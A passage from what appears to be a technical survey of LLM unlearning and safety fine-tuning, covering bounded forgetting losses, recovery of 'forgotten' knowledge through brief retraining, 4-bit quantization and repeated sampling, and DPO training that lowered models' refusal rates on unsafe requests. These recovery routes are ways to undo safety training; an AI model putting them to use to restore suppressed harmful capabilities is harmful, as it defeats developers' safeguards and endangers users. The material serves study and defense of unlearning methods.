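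In the same experiment, NPO without a retain loss cut the model's score on the MMLU exam from 68.1% to 36.3%, where guessing would give 25%. With a retain loss, the score was 62.5%. Gradient ascent did only slightly worse than NPO in each case, at 33.9% alone and 60.7% with a retain loss, so most of the protection came from the retain loss and little from the fading weight.

*MUSE* (2024), a benchmark built on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, scores how well a model still answers questions about the material it should keep. NPO alone, with β at 0.1, lowered this score from 55.2 to 0.0 on the articles and from 66.9 to 0.0 on the books, as did gradient ascent. With a retain loss, NPO scored 40.5 on the articles and 22.8 on the books, while gradient ascent scored 27.3 and 10.7. The experiment stopped each run after the first pass in which the score fell below a retrained model's,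 so the collapse to zero must have happened within a single pass. This fits the finding that the weight stays near 1 early on.

The retain loss did not make the forgetting thorough either. On the news articles, the model almost stopped reproducing the forgotten text word for word, but it still scored 54.6 on questions about the articles' content, compared with 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for the retrained model.

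Slow drift adds to the early damage. At each training step, Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared the gradient of the unlearning loss with that of the ordinary loss on other data. They found that NPO's updates still hurt performance on that data overall. Each step did little harm compared with gradient ascent, but the harm accumulated. They conclude that unlearning losses still need a retain term in practice.

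A fading penalty also makes the retain loss more effective. The penalty on an answer shrinks once the model has forgotten it, so the retain loss makes up a growing share of the update. The retain loss can then repair damage from the first passes, if the retain set covers the damaged abilities.

NPO models still produce poor outputs. Fan and colleagues print answers from one that repeat the same text over and over. In *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), Gu, Du and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods on hazardous biological knowledge. When they asked an NPO model about Vioxx, a painkiller its maker withdrew because of heart risks, it produced repeated, abnormal tokens. They also gave models multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. Some models trained with gradient ascent or its relatives often chose it, but they also chose an irrelevant sentence about the weather when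 it was in the same position. When the researchers varied the position, the models' preference dropped towards chance, so the penalty had evidently not taught them to recognize what they no longer knew.

### Unlikelihood training, an older loss that fades

A loss with a similar brake existed five years before NPO. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. For a token c that the model should avoid, their unlikelihood loss is

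L = −log(1 − p(c))

This loss is zero when p(c) is zero, so it is bounded below. Its gradient is p(c)/(1 − p(c)) times the gradient of log p(c), which makes the penalty weight

w = p(c)/(1 − p(c))

The basic push on the token's own logit is 1 − p(c). Multiplying it by this weight leaves p(c), so the push weakens as the token becomes less likely, the reverse of what happens in gradient ascent. The push is 0.6 instead of 0.4 for a token with probability 0.6, and 0.01 instead of 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01.

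Welleck and colleagues always combined the penalty with ordinary training. In one version, they trained on Wikipedia text and penalized words that had already appeared in the passage. In another, they let a trained model continue a passage, penalized the phrases it repeated, and mixed these updates equally with ordinary ones. After 1,500 updates in the second version, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 13.7%, and perplexity improved slightly, from 25.6 to 25.4. Using both versions cut repetition to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text, at a perplexity of 26.7.

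The result shows that a penalty can remove a bad habit without making a model worse at predicting text, but it doesn't show how much the weight contributed. Half the updates were ordinary training, which served as a retain loss. The second version was also on-policy and penalized the words the model currently rated most likely, and even gradient ascent does relatively little damage when applied to such words.

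### Weighting by a ratio or by a probability

The unlikelihood weight shrinks with a token's current probability, whereas the NPO weight shrinks as a response's probability falls below its value at the start of training. The two differ most when the token or response was unlikely from the start. In the four-token example, token D has a probability of 0.01. NPO's first step against it has a weight of 1, so it is identical to the gradient ascent step that took probability from B and C and gave it to A. An unlikelihood step would lower D's logit by only 0.01 and leave the distribution almost unchanged. NPO's weight for the next step is 0.38 if β is 1, but still 0.93 if β is 0.1.

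A ratio also gives a well-memorized answer and a barely known one the same weight if both become a hundred times less likely, even if the first fell from 0.9 to 0.009 and the second from 0.001 to 0.00001. Fan and colleagues argue that NPO therefore puts too much weight on answers the model hardly knew and too little on those it knew best. In their tests on the 5% task, forget quality was close to zero for strongly memorized answers. It was also lower for the shorter half of the answers (0.58) than for the longer half (0.81).

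The absolute probability of any long response is tiny. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9 gives the whole response a probability of only 0.005, so a weight based on that number would be close to zero before training began. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because it starts at 1 for responses of any length. Losses that use absolute probability have to apply it token by token, as unlikelihood training does, or correct for length, as Fan and colleagues' proposed loss does.

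For safety fine-tuning, the choice of weight matters most for harmful responses that the model seldom gives. A weight based on the ratio starts at full strength even on text that is already unlikely, where a penalty most distorts the rest of the distribution. A weight based on absolute probability avoids that distortion but leaves rare harmful responses about as likely as they were.

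## Later bounded forgetting losses and what they leave in the model

NPO's penalty fades but never quite stops, and a model trained with it still needs a retain loss. Researchers have since looked for firmer limits. Some give the loss a point where its gradient is exactly zero. Others restrict how far the weights can move, or add safe answers as training targets.

### A loss with an exact stopping point

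Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train the model to be uncertain about the forgotten text instead of penalizing the correct tokens. Their loss depends on the entropy H of the model's predictions at each position. Entropy is highest when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely, and it then equals log V. For a text of N tokens the loss is

L = (1/N) Σ max(0, τ log V − H(pₜ))

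Here pₜ is the distribution at position t, and τ is a fraction, set to 0.7. Once the entropy at a position reaches 70% of the maximum, that position adds nothing to the loss or its gradient. The loss always lies between 0 and τ log V and needs no reference model.

For a Llama 3 model, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, the threshold corresponds to an even choice among roughly 3,800 of them. The threshold limits only the model's overall confidence, so the loss could be zero while the correct token keeps a probability of up to about 35%, if the rest is spread evenly over the vocabulary.

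Training went much further than that in practice. On TOFU's 10% task, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained with BLADE ended with a utility of 0.593 and gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.009. The retrained model's figures were 0.591 and 0.116, and NPO's were 0.393 and 0.213. BLADE did less well on MUSE's news articles, where the model still scored 54.5 on questions about the forgotten text, compared with 32.4 for the retrained model.

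The loss is only part of the method. Before each forgetting step, BLADE takes three ordinary training steps on the retain set. The forgetting step also includes a penalty for exceeding a budget on the retain loss, and the weight of this penalty rises quickly after a violation and falls slowly afterwards. All updates go into adapters. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues changed one part at a time on the Harry Potter books, with a single random seed:

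| Version | Questions on forgotten text | Word-for-word recall | Questions on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.0 | 0.0 | 65.8 |
| No entropy threshold (τ = 1) | 16.1 | 0.3 | 60.4 |
| No retain penalty in the forgetting step | 0.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 |
| Gradient ascent as the forgetting loss | 0.6 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| NPO as the forgetting loss | 45.7 | 99.7 | 66.2 |

The exact stopping point helped a little. Removing the retain penalty did far more damage, and the model lost nearly everything even though its forgetting loss was bounded. In the last row, the model kept its abilities but forgot almost nothing. This result is weak evidence about NPO in general, because the other settings were chosen for the entropy loss.

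A model trained to be uncertain sometimes answers questions about forgotten material with meaningless tokens. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that this can be better than a plausible falsehood, and that a developer could replace such output with "I don't know".

### Limits on how far the weights move

The sine-bounded adapters of Garg and colleagues limit the weights instead of the loss. If W₀ is a frozen weight matrix and A and B are the adapter's two small trained matrices, the new weights are

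W = W₀ + sin(ωABᵀ)

The sine applies to each entry separately, so no weight can change by more than 1. The constant ω sets the frequency of the sine.

They tested this on TOFU's 10% task with Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, and combined ascent with a retain loss. With ordinary adapters, the size of the gradient reached about 10^5 within 1,000 steps. With the sine, it stayed between about 10 and 100, forget quality was 0.94, and utility was 0.52, the same as before unlearning. Ordinary adapters gave a forget quality of 10^(−15) and a utility of 0.28, though these figures come from earlier papers. The method did more damage on MUSE's news articles, where the score on retained text fell from 55.2 to 42.1.

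Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid ascent altogether. They first train a copy of the model to memorize the forget set even better, while a second term keeps its predictions on the retain set close to those of the reference model. Then they move the weights the opposite way:

θ_forget = θ_ref + α(θ_ref − θ_mem)

Here θ_ref and θ_mem are the weights of the reference model and the memorizing copy, and α scales the final change to the weights. Training uses ordinary gradient descent on a loss that cannot fall below zero. The final change has a fixed size, so the weights cannot keep drifting.

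On MUSE's news articles with Llama-2-7B, the results depended strongly on α:

| α | Questions on forgotten text | Word-for-word recall | Questions on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 58.4 | 55.2 |
| 0.5 | 38.6 | 36.5 | 56.2 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 18.2 | 55.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 54.9 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 49.5 |

These scores are very good, and damage appeared only at the largest α. The gain was smaller on TOFU, where forget quality peaked at 0.06, just above the usual threshold, when α was 4 and fell to 0.03 when α was 8.

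The method relies on the model being roughly linear near its starting point, so that reversing the weight change reverses the change in behaviour. In that case the final move resembles a gradient ascent update of limited length and can squeeze the other tokens in the same way. In the four-token example, one step towards D lowers the logits of A, B and C by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09. Reversing those changes with α at 4 gives A, B, C and D probabilities of about 0.85, 0.13, 0.02 and 0.00002, so A gains at the expense of B and C. Stopping after this move and using the retain term protect the model. Huang and colleagues also found that NPO moves the weights in almost exactly the opposite direction to memorization, which supports this reading.

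To apply the method to harmful trajectories, a safety developer would also have to make a more harmful model first, and then keep that model secure or delete it.

### Safe answers as part of the target

Another way to steady gradient ascent is to show the model what to say instead. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, pair each forgotten answer with K − 1 safe ones. These are similar examples from the retain set, refusals such as "I don't know", or text written by GPT-4o-mini. A smoothing rate r then sets the weight of each example, where a positive weight means learning and a negative one means ascent:

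- the forgotten answer has weight −(1 − r + r/K);
- each safe answer has weight −r/K.

With r at 0, this is plain gradient ascent. The sign of r is easy to misread, because the model learns the safe answers only when r is negative. A positive r trains the model against them too, which may explain why the best values of r in the experiments were often negative.

The weights always add up to −1. If r is −2 and there are four safe answers, so that K is 5, the forgotten answer has weight −2.6 and each safe answer has weight +0.4. The model learns something useful, but the ascent is 2.6 times as strong as before. The safe answers change the direction of the update, but the loss still has no lower limit.

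The results varied across models. On TOFU's 1% task, forget quality for OPT-2.7B rose from 0.05 with plain gradient ascent to 0.40 with r at −4, and utility barely changed. For Llama-2-7B, forget quality stayed at or below 0.007 when the safe answers came from the retain set, but reached 0.27 when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. For Phi-1.5, switching to GPT-4o-mini's answers made forget quality worse.

The model could still collapse. In the Harry Potter test where plain ascent had driven OPT-2.7B's perplexity to about 10^71, a smoothing rate of −2 lowered it to about 670,000, compared with 16 for the original model. Pang and colleagues ran the smoothed tests themselves but took the plain ascent figure from an earlier paper. Safe answers can therefore steer ascent, but some other limit still has to stop it.

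### Forgotten answers that return after brief retraining

Letting the penalty fade protects the model, but the penalty weakens while the response still has some probability, and the knowledge behind the response may be largely intact.

Yin and colleagues measured what remains after unlearning with an answer margin, which is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor at the point in the answer where the model is least certain. On TOFU's 10% task, a retrained model with 1 billion parameters had an average margin of −4.0, which means the competitor was typically about 55 times as likely as the correct token. After NPO the margin was −2.0, or about 8 times. They tested 14 unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama 3 model, and the margin stayed above the retrained model's in 41 of the 42 cases. The exception had lost nearly all its utility.

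Yin and colleagues start their explanation with what they call token-saturating losses, whose gradient with respect to a token's logit vanishes as the token's probability approaches zero. NPO behaved this way at every checkpoint they examined. The forget and retain sets share many phrases, so the retain loss makes some of the forgotten tokens more likely again. As the gradient from the forgetting loss shrinks, training settles where the two losses balance, and they argue that further passes with the same loss would leave the model there.

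This account is incomplete, and fading is probably one of several causes. The theorem assumes that the retain loss keeps the correct tokens above some floor, although direct measurements confirmed its conclusion in 34 of the 42 cases. Four of the 14 methods don't have token-saturating losses, yet they also stopped above the retrained model's margin, except in the one collapsed case.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the remaining margin matters by briefly retraining each model on 20 of the forgotten questions and answers, then asking it about the others. They scored the replies with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On the smallest model, the 14 methods averaged 0.41, and NPO scored 0.35.

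These scores are hard to interpret because a fluent guess in the right format shares many words with the true answer. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of 0.38 for a retrained model of the same kind on the same task, so some of what the attack restored may have been the style of the answers. The fair comparison is a retrained model that receives the same 20 examples. The differences between methods are stronger evidence. Methods that left higher margins also tended to score higher after the attack, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for the smallest model and 0.78 for the largest.

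An exact stopping point did not solve the problem either. After one pass of training on the forget set, BLADE's combined score for forgetting and utility fell by 69% on average. That test is easier to fail because the model is trained on the same answers it is then tested on, so even a model that had never seen them before would learn some.

Yin and colleagues propose to tie the end of the penalty to a target margin instead of a low probability. Their additional loss, averaged over the tokens of the forgotten answers, is

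L = (1/κ) log(1 + exp(κ(m − m_ref)))

Here m is the current margin at a token, m_ref is the retrained model's margin there, and κ is 5. The derivative with respect to m stays close to 1 while m is well above m_ref, no matter how unlikely the token has become, and fades only when m falls below m_ref. This loss is also bounded, so the benefit of bounding does not depend on stopping early.

Eighty further training steps with this loss reduced the average ROUGE-L after retraining from 0.41 to 0.18, but also reduced utility from 0.27 to 0.11. A fluent model that lacked the knowledge would score well above 0.18, so part of the improvement may come from damage to the model's writing. Accuracy on the MMLU exam changed by no more than 0.03 for 11 of the 14 methods on the two larger models, which suggests that most of the underlying knowledge survived.

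### Rare responses and repeated sampling

The probability left on an unwanted response can matter even if nobody retrains the model. Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. A deployed model usually samples from its distribution, so it can produce a response that greedy decoding would never select.

If a response has probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in k attempts is

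1 − (1 − p)^k

A response with a probability of 0.1% has a 99.9% chance of not appearing on a given attempt. The chance that it stays absent for 1,000 attempts is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so it appears at least once with a probability of about 63%. The same formula gives:

| Probability per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
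| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Each tenfold reduction in the probability of a response lets the model handle ten times as many attempts at the same risk. A fading penalty makes these reductions harder to achieve. If NPO with β = 1 has lowered a response's probability from 1% to 0.1%, the weight on that response has already fallen to 0.18, and at 0.001% it would be 0.002.

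Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this effect. They score each sampled answer for how much forgotten information it reveals, and leak@k is the expected highest score among k samples. If the scores are simply 0 or 1, they can estimate it from a larger batch of n samples, c of which leak:

leak@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k that contain no leak. On TOFU, MUSE's news articles and a test of hazardous knowledge, leakage rose sharply with k for nearly all existing methods. The proposed explanation is that unlearning often suppresses mainly the start of an answer, so once sampling produces the first sensitive token, the model generates the rest with high confidence.

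One of their examples also shows why a baseline is necessary. When they asked for the new number of a Polish bus route after NPO, greedy decoding gave unrelated text, but at least one of 64 samples contained the right number. The retrained model, which had not trained on the article, also gave the right number in at least one of its 64 samples, so a correct answer among that many attempts can be a lucky guess rather than a leak.

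To reduce leakage, Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled the current model during training and added its most revealing answers to the forget set. This moves the training data closer to on-policy samples, so training also penalizes rewordings that the original set doesn't contain. On TOFU, the resulting model leaked almost nothing in 128 samples.

### Rounding the weights can undo the training

Developers often quantize a model before deploying it, rounding its weights to fewer possible values to save memory. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that, on MUSE's news articles, unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the forgotten text on average. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits each, they had about 54%.

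Rounding weights to 4 bits probably restores forgotten material because the changes made by unlearning are too small. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that unlearning with a retain loss changes most weights by less than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values. Suppose that gap is 0.02, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.020 to 0.023. Rounding returns it to 0.020. With 8 bits the gap is about 16 times smaller, so the change survives. *DurableUn* (2026) reports no recovery at 8 bits for any of seven methods, but substantial recovery at 4 bits for those that had really forgotten.

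Rounding a model's weights can also undo some of the damage. When Wang, Deng and colleagues used NPO without a retain loss, the model scored 0.0 on both forgotten and retained text, but rounding its weights to 4 bits raised the scores to 25.4 and 27.9. Some of the abilities that had seemed lost were evidently still recoverable. A model ruined by gradient ascent alone stayed at zero on both after rounding, presumably because its weights had moved too far.

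Wang, Deng and colleagues add that the forgetting loss rises steeply around the unlearned weights, so small weight changes affect forgetting more than other abilities. They simulated rounding during training and updated only the layers most involved in forgetting. For gradient ascent with a retain loss, this lowered the rounded model's score on forgotten text from 50.1 to 28.3, but its score on retained text also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8.

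Other methods withstand rounding better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a score of 28.8 on the forgotten news articles after 4-bit rounding, which is 9.4 points higher than before rounding but still below the 35.4 of a retrained model rounded the same way. *KUDA* (2026), which unlearns by changing the model's internal representations, found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. Recovery through rounding is therefore a weakness of particular methods, and developers can test for it with little compute.

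### When suppression is enough

One reply to these results is that safety fine-tuning has a more modest goal than unlearning. A person who asks a company to delete private data wants the data gone, whereas a developer doing safety fine-tuning may only need the model to stop acting in a certain way. Removing the knowledge would sometimes be a mistake, because an agent that deleted files against instructions still has to know how to delete files when a user asks.

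Suppression is a reasonable goal if outsiders cannot retrain the model and the developer tests the same rounded version it deploys. BLADE offers some support for this. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tried two standard prompts designed to get around the unlearning, the model revealed forgotten TOFU answers in only 2% to 3% of cases. The retraining that broke the method required access to the weights and the forgotten data.

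The reply is much weaker for a model with public weights, since anyone can retrain it. It is also weak if the knowledge itself is dangerous, because a user who wants instructions for making a poison may need only one correct answer and can keep asking. An agent can run the same risk without a hostile user, because it takes many actions. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of being seriously harmful, a task with 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of including at least one such action.

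The acceptable probability therefore depends on how often people will use the model and how much harm one failure does. To keep the chance of any failure in a million attempts below 1%, the probability per attempt must be at most about one in a hundred million. Direct sampling can hardly confirm a probability that small. A developer who samples 3,000 responses and finds none harmful can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 0.1%.

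## Preference training that made models refuse less

Unlike a forget set, a preference pair includes a replacement for the unwanted response, so a developer can pair a harmful answer with a refusal and use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the refusal. DPO can still make a model refuse less, even though it looks safer than a penalty alone because half of every update pulls the model towards a good response. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO only to teach two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, and both ended up refusing less often than before.

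### A gap that widens while both responses fall

The DPO loss depends only on r₁/r₂, the likelihood ratio of the preferred response divided by that of the rejected one. The loss is therefore the same if the preferred response becomes ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, or if the preferred response becomes ten times less likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely. In both cases, r₁/r₂ rises from 1 to 100.

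The penalty weight depends on the same quotient. Differentiating the loss gives

w = r₂^β/(r₁^β + r₂^β)

DPO's weight multiplies both the term that makes the preferred response more likely and the term that makes the rejected one less likely. NPO's penalty shrinks as the unwanted response becomes less likely, but DPO's weight starts at one half and stays there even if each response becomes a million times less likely.

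By 2024, several research groups had noticed that preferred responses often lose probability during DPO. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, which they say occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the training data.

Whether displacement causes harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, such as the same refusal in different words, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse, such as the instructions the model should have refused to give.

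### Teaching refusal with pairs of refusals

Razin and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, two open models that already refused most unsafe requests. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for measuring refusals, and generated two responses to each prompt from each model. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. If both had the same label, they used a separate reward model to pick the preferred one. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

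On the unsafe requests used for training, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on the test prompts dropped by similar amounts. The common trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain these drops, because the training data included nothing meant to keep the models helpful.

The preference pairs caused this. The models usually refused, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO then raised one refusal relative to the other, penalizing a response the developer would have accepted. Lowering the probability of a likely response frees probability for all the others, as the four-token example showed, and here some of it went to harmful answers.

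Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences among refusals did not cause the drop in refusal rates. Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, as they had with the full data. The drop is more surprising for the pairs of refusals, since every response in that data was safe, whereas each pair of non-refusals pulls the model towards an answer it should not give.

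### One prompt and one word

Earlier work had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, conflicts among many training examples, long responses or the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. To test whether any of these is necessary, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, such as one claiming that the ends justify the means. After a brief round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of answers.

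| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

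The probabilities show the largest fall during training, averaged over the ten prompts. Versions of a word that differ in capitalization or a leading space are separate tokens, so in the "Yes over No" rows the model mostly switched to another way of writing "yes". That displacement is benign, even where the preferred token's probability fell almost to zero.

The outcome was much worse when the two answers meant nearly the same thing. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Training it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" made "No" and "Never" more likely. Similar failures occurred in models without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO, a related preference loss. The training used only one example and one token per answer, so neither conflicts between examples nor response length can be the cause.

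### Why similar responses fall together

The preferred response falls when the push against the rejected one carries over to it too strongly. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two responses' log-likelihoods. If training takes very small steps on a single pair, then

rate of change of log π(y⁺) = c × (‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, c is positive, and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is the inner product of the gradients, which is large when the same change in the parameters would affect both responses. The first term is the direct effect of training on the preferred response, and the second is the penalty's side effect on that response. If the second term is larger, the preferred response becomes less likely even though the update trains the model towards it.

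This can happen only if g⁻ is longer than g⁺. A refusal that is already likely has a short gradient, so training on it raises its probability only weakly, and training against a similar but less likely refusal can lower its probability by more.

To find out which responses overlap in this way, Razin and colleagues looked at how a model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. The model also stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of its unembedding and the hidden embedding. The theory treats the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust them directly, which leaves out the details of the network.

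For one-token answers, write W₊ and W₋ for the unembeddings of the preferred and the rejected token. The theorem states that the preferred token's log-probability changes more unfavourably the larger this expression is:

⟨W₊, W₋⟩ + Σ π(z) ⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩

The sum covers all other tokens z, each weighted by its current probability π(z). The first term is large when the two answers have similar vectors, and the second is large when the vectors of likely alternatives point in the same direction as the difference between the answers' vectors.

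A companion theorem shows that, among the tokens outside the pair, log-probability grows fastest for those with the largest ⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩. Which tokens gain most therefore depends on the difference between the two answers' vectors, where their shared meaning largely cancels out.

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how. The first coordinate is positive for agreement and negative for disagreement, and the second measures how ordinary a one-word reply is. Suppose "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1, −1), "Nope" is (−1, 0.5) and "Yes" is (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2). The disagreement cancels, so training teaches the model to prefer ordinary replies. The inner product with this difference is 1 for "Nope" and 2 for "Yes", so "Yes" gains more.

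Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real unembeddings, which have far more dimensions. For the pairs they tested, most of the difference vector was perpendicular to the preferred token's own vector. Since directions among these vectors often encode meaning, this helps explain why tokens with unrelated or opposite meanings can gain probability.

### A score for risky pairs

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response, and H⁻ the corresponding sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

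CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

This score has the same form as the expression for the rate of change, with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts more displacement. The exact theorem gives each pair of positions its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues found that more than 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, and simplified the score by setting them all to 1. Computing the score for a whole dataset takes one pass through the data and no training.

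The simplified score worked well in tests. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and took sets of 512 pairs from five points in each ranking, from lowest to highest. They trained models on each set separately. On UltraFeedback, the higher the scores in a set, the further the probability of the preferred responses fell, without exception. In the sets with the lowest scores, the preferred responses became more likely.

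Ranking the pairs by edit distance did not predict displacement, although other researchers had suggested looking for pairs whose texts differ little. Comparing only the last hidden embeddings did not predict it either. A developer who reads through the pairs may therefore miss many of the risky ones.

The score favours long rejected responses. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a longer rejected response raises the score just by adding terms to the sum. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues averaged over positions instead of summing.

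### Better pairs or a supervised term

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the loss of refusals on SORRY-Bench. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when more pairs were kept. Most of the pairs a developer would collect this way were therefore harmful to train on.

The score ranked pairs much as a person might. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to score low, while pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals scored high. Discarding every pair whose responses the judge labelled the same would probably achieve part of the benefit without computing any scores.

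Starting with pairs whose two responses differed more also worked. SORRY-Bench includes responses from models with and without safety training, and people have labelled each response as a refusal or not. When Razin and colleagues trained on pairs from this collection, the preferred responses became more likely and the models kept refusing.

The other remedy keeps all the pairs and adds a supervised training term, with weight λ, on the preferred responses. This adds λ‖g⁺‖² to the rate of change of the preferred response's log-probability, which counteracts the spillover. The term prevented the drop in refusal rates, but filtering raised them further. This makes sense if most of the pairs contain two refusals, because the extra term offsets the penalty on refusals without removing it.

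The weight of the supervised term is also hard to choose. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that DPO's own pull on the preferred response weakens as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, while the supervised term keeps a fixed weight. With common settings, the supervised term is at least ten times as strong from the start. In a deliberately extreme run, training a small model with both terms on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes drove the probability of the preferred responses towards 100% and took the model far from the reference model. A lower weight, however, may fail to stop the displacement.

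### The squeezing effect in preference training

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the falling probabilities to the squeezing effect, in which penalizing an already unlikely token moves probability to the most likely token. Preference datasets often contain responses written by people or other models, so the model being trained may assign low probability to both responses in a pair.

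They tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 5,000 from an Anthropic dataset of human preferences. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many responses besides the two in the pair, including rephrasings by ChatGPT, answers to different questions and random English sentences. During DPO, none of the responses they tracked became more likely. The probability of the rejected responses fell faster than that of the preferred ones, so the gap between them widened as intended.

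Ren and Sutherland looked for the missing probability in the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response, whether or not that token actually came next. The combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses only from −130 to −90. DPO was adding probability to tokens that were already the most likely, regardless of whether people preferred them. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

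However, squeezing alone can't explain why preferred responses become less likely. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding is fixed and the answers are single tokens, DPO never makes the preferred token less likely. The penalty on the dispreferred token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its probability, but the pull towards the preferred token lowers those logits by the same amounts. These effects cancel, leaving only a rise in the preferred token's logit and a fall in the dispreferred token's. With single-token answers, the preferred token can therefore become less likely only if training also changes the hidden embedding.

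The two accounts are easier to reconcile for longer responses. Once the preferred and rejected responses diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different contexts. The penalty on a rejected token then no longer has an equal and opposite term at the same position to offset it, so squeezing can occur there. Because all responses depend on the same parameters, the effects spread to other responses, including the preferred one.

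#### On-policy pairs

On-policy preference training often outperforms off-policy training. Ren and Sutherland give weaker squeezing as one reason, since a model's own samples tend to be responses to which it assigns high probability.

The SORRY-Bench experiment shows a drawback of on-policy sampling. Razin and colleagues sampled its pairs from the same models they trained, though only once, before training began. A model that usually refuses will usually produce two refusals, and similar pairs like these cause displacement. On-policy sampling reduces squeezing but can make the pairs less distinct, so a developer who uses it still has to check how the two responses in each pair differ.

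Ren and Sutherland propose a different repair, which seems odd at first. Before DPO, they fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones. The rejected responses are then no longer unlikely when the penalty arrives, and the squeeze is weaker. They compared the results with those of the usual procedure:

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 |
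|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra training made the model slightly worse at first and better after DPO. It suits datasets like these, in which the rejected response is often reasonable but worse than the chosen one. With a dataset of harmful behaviour, the extra training would teach the model to behave harmfully, and DPO would have to undo that.

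### When displacement does no harm

Preference training has improved many widely used models, including Zephyr, Mixtral and Llama 3, even though displacement is common. Razin and colleagues cite this success and don't claim that displacement is usually catastrophic. A request for a summary or a recipe has many good answers, so if the preferred one loses probability, an equally good one may gain it.

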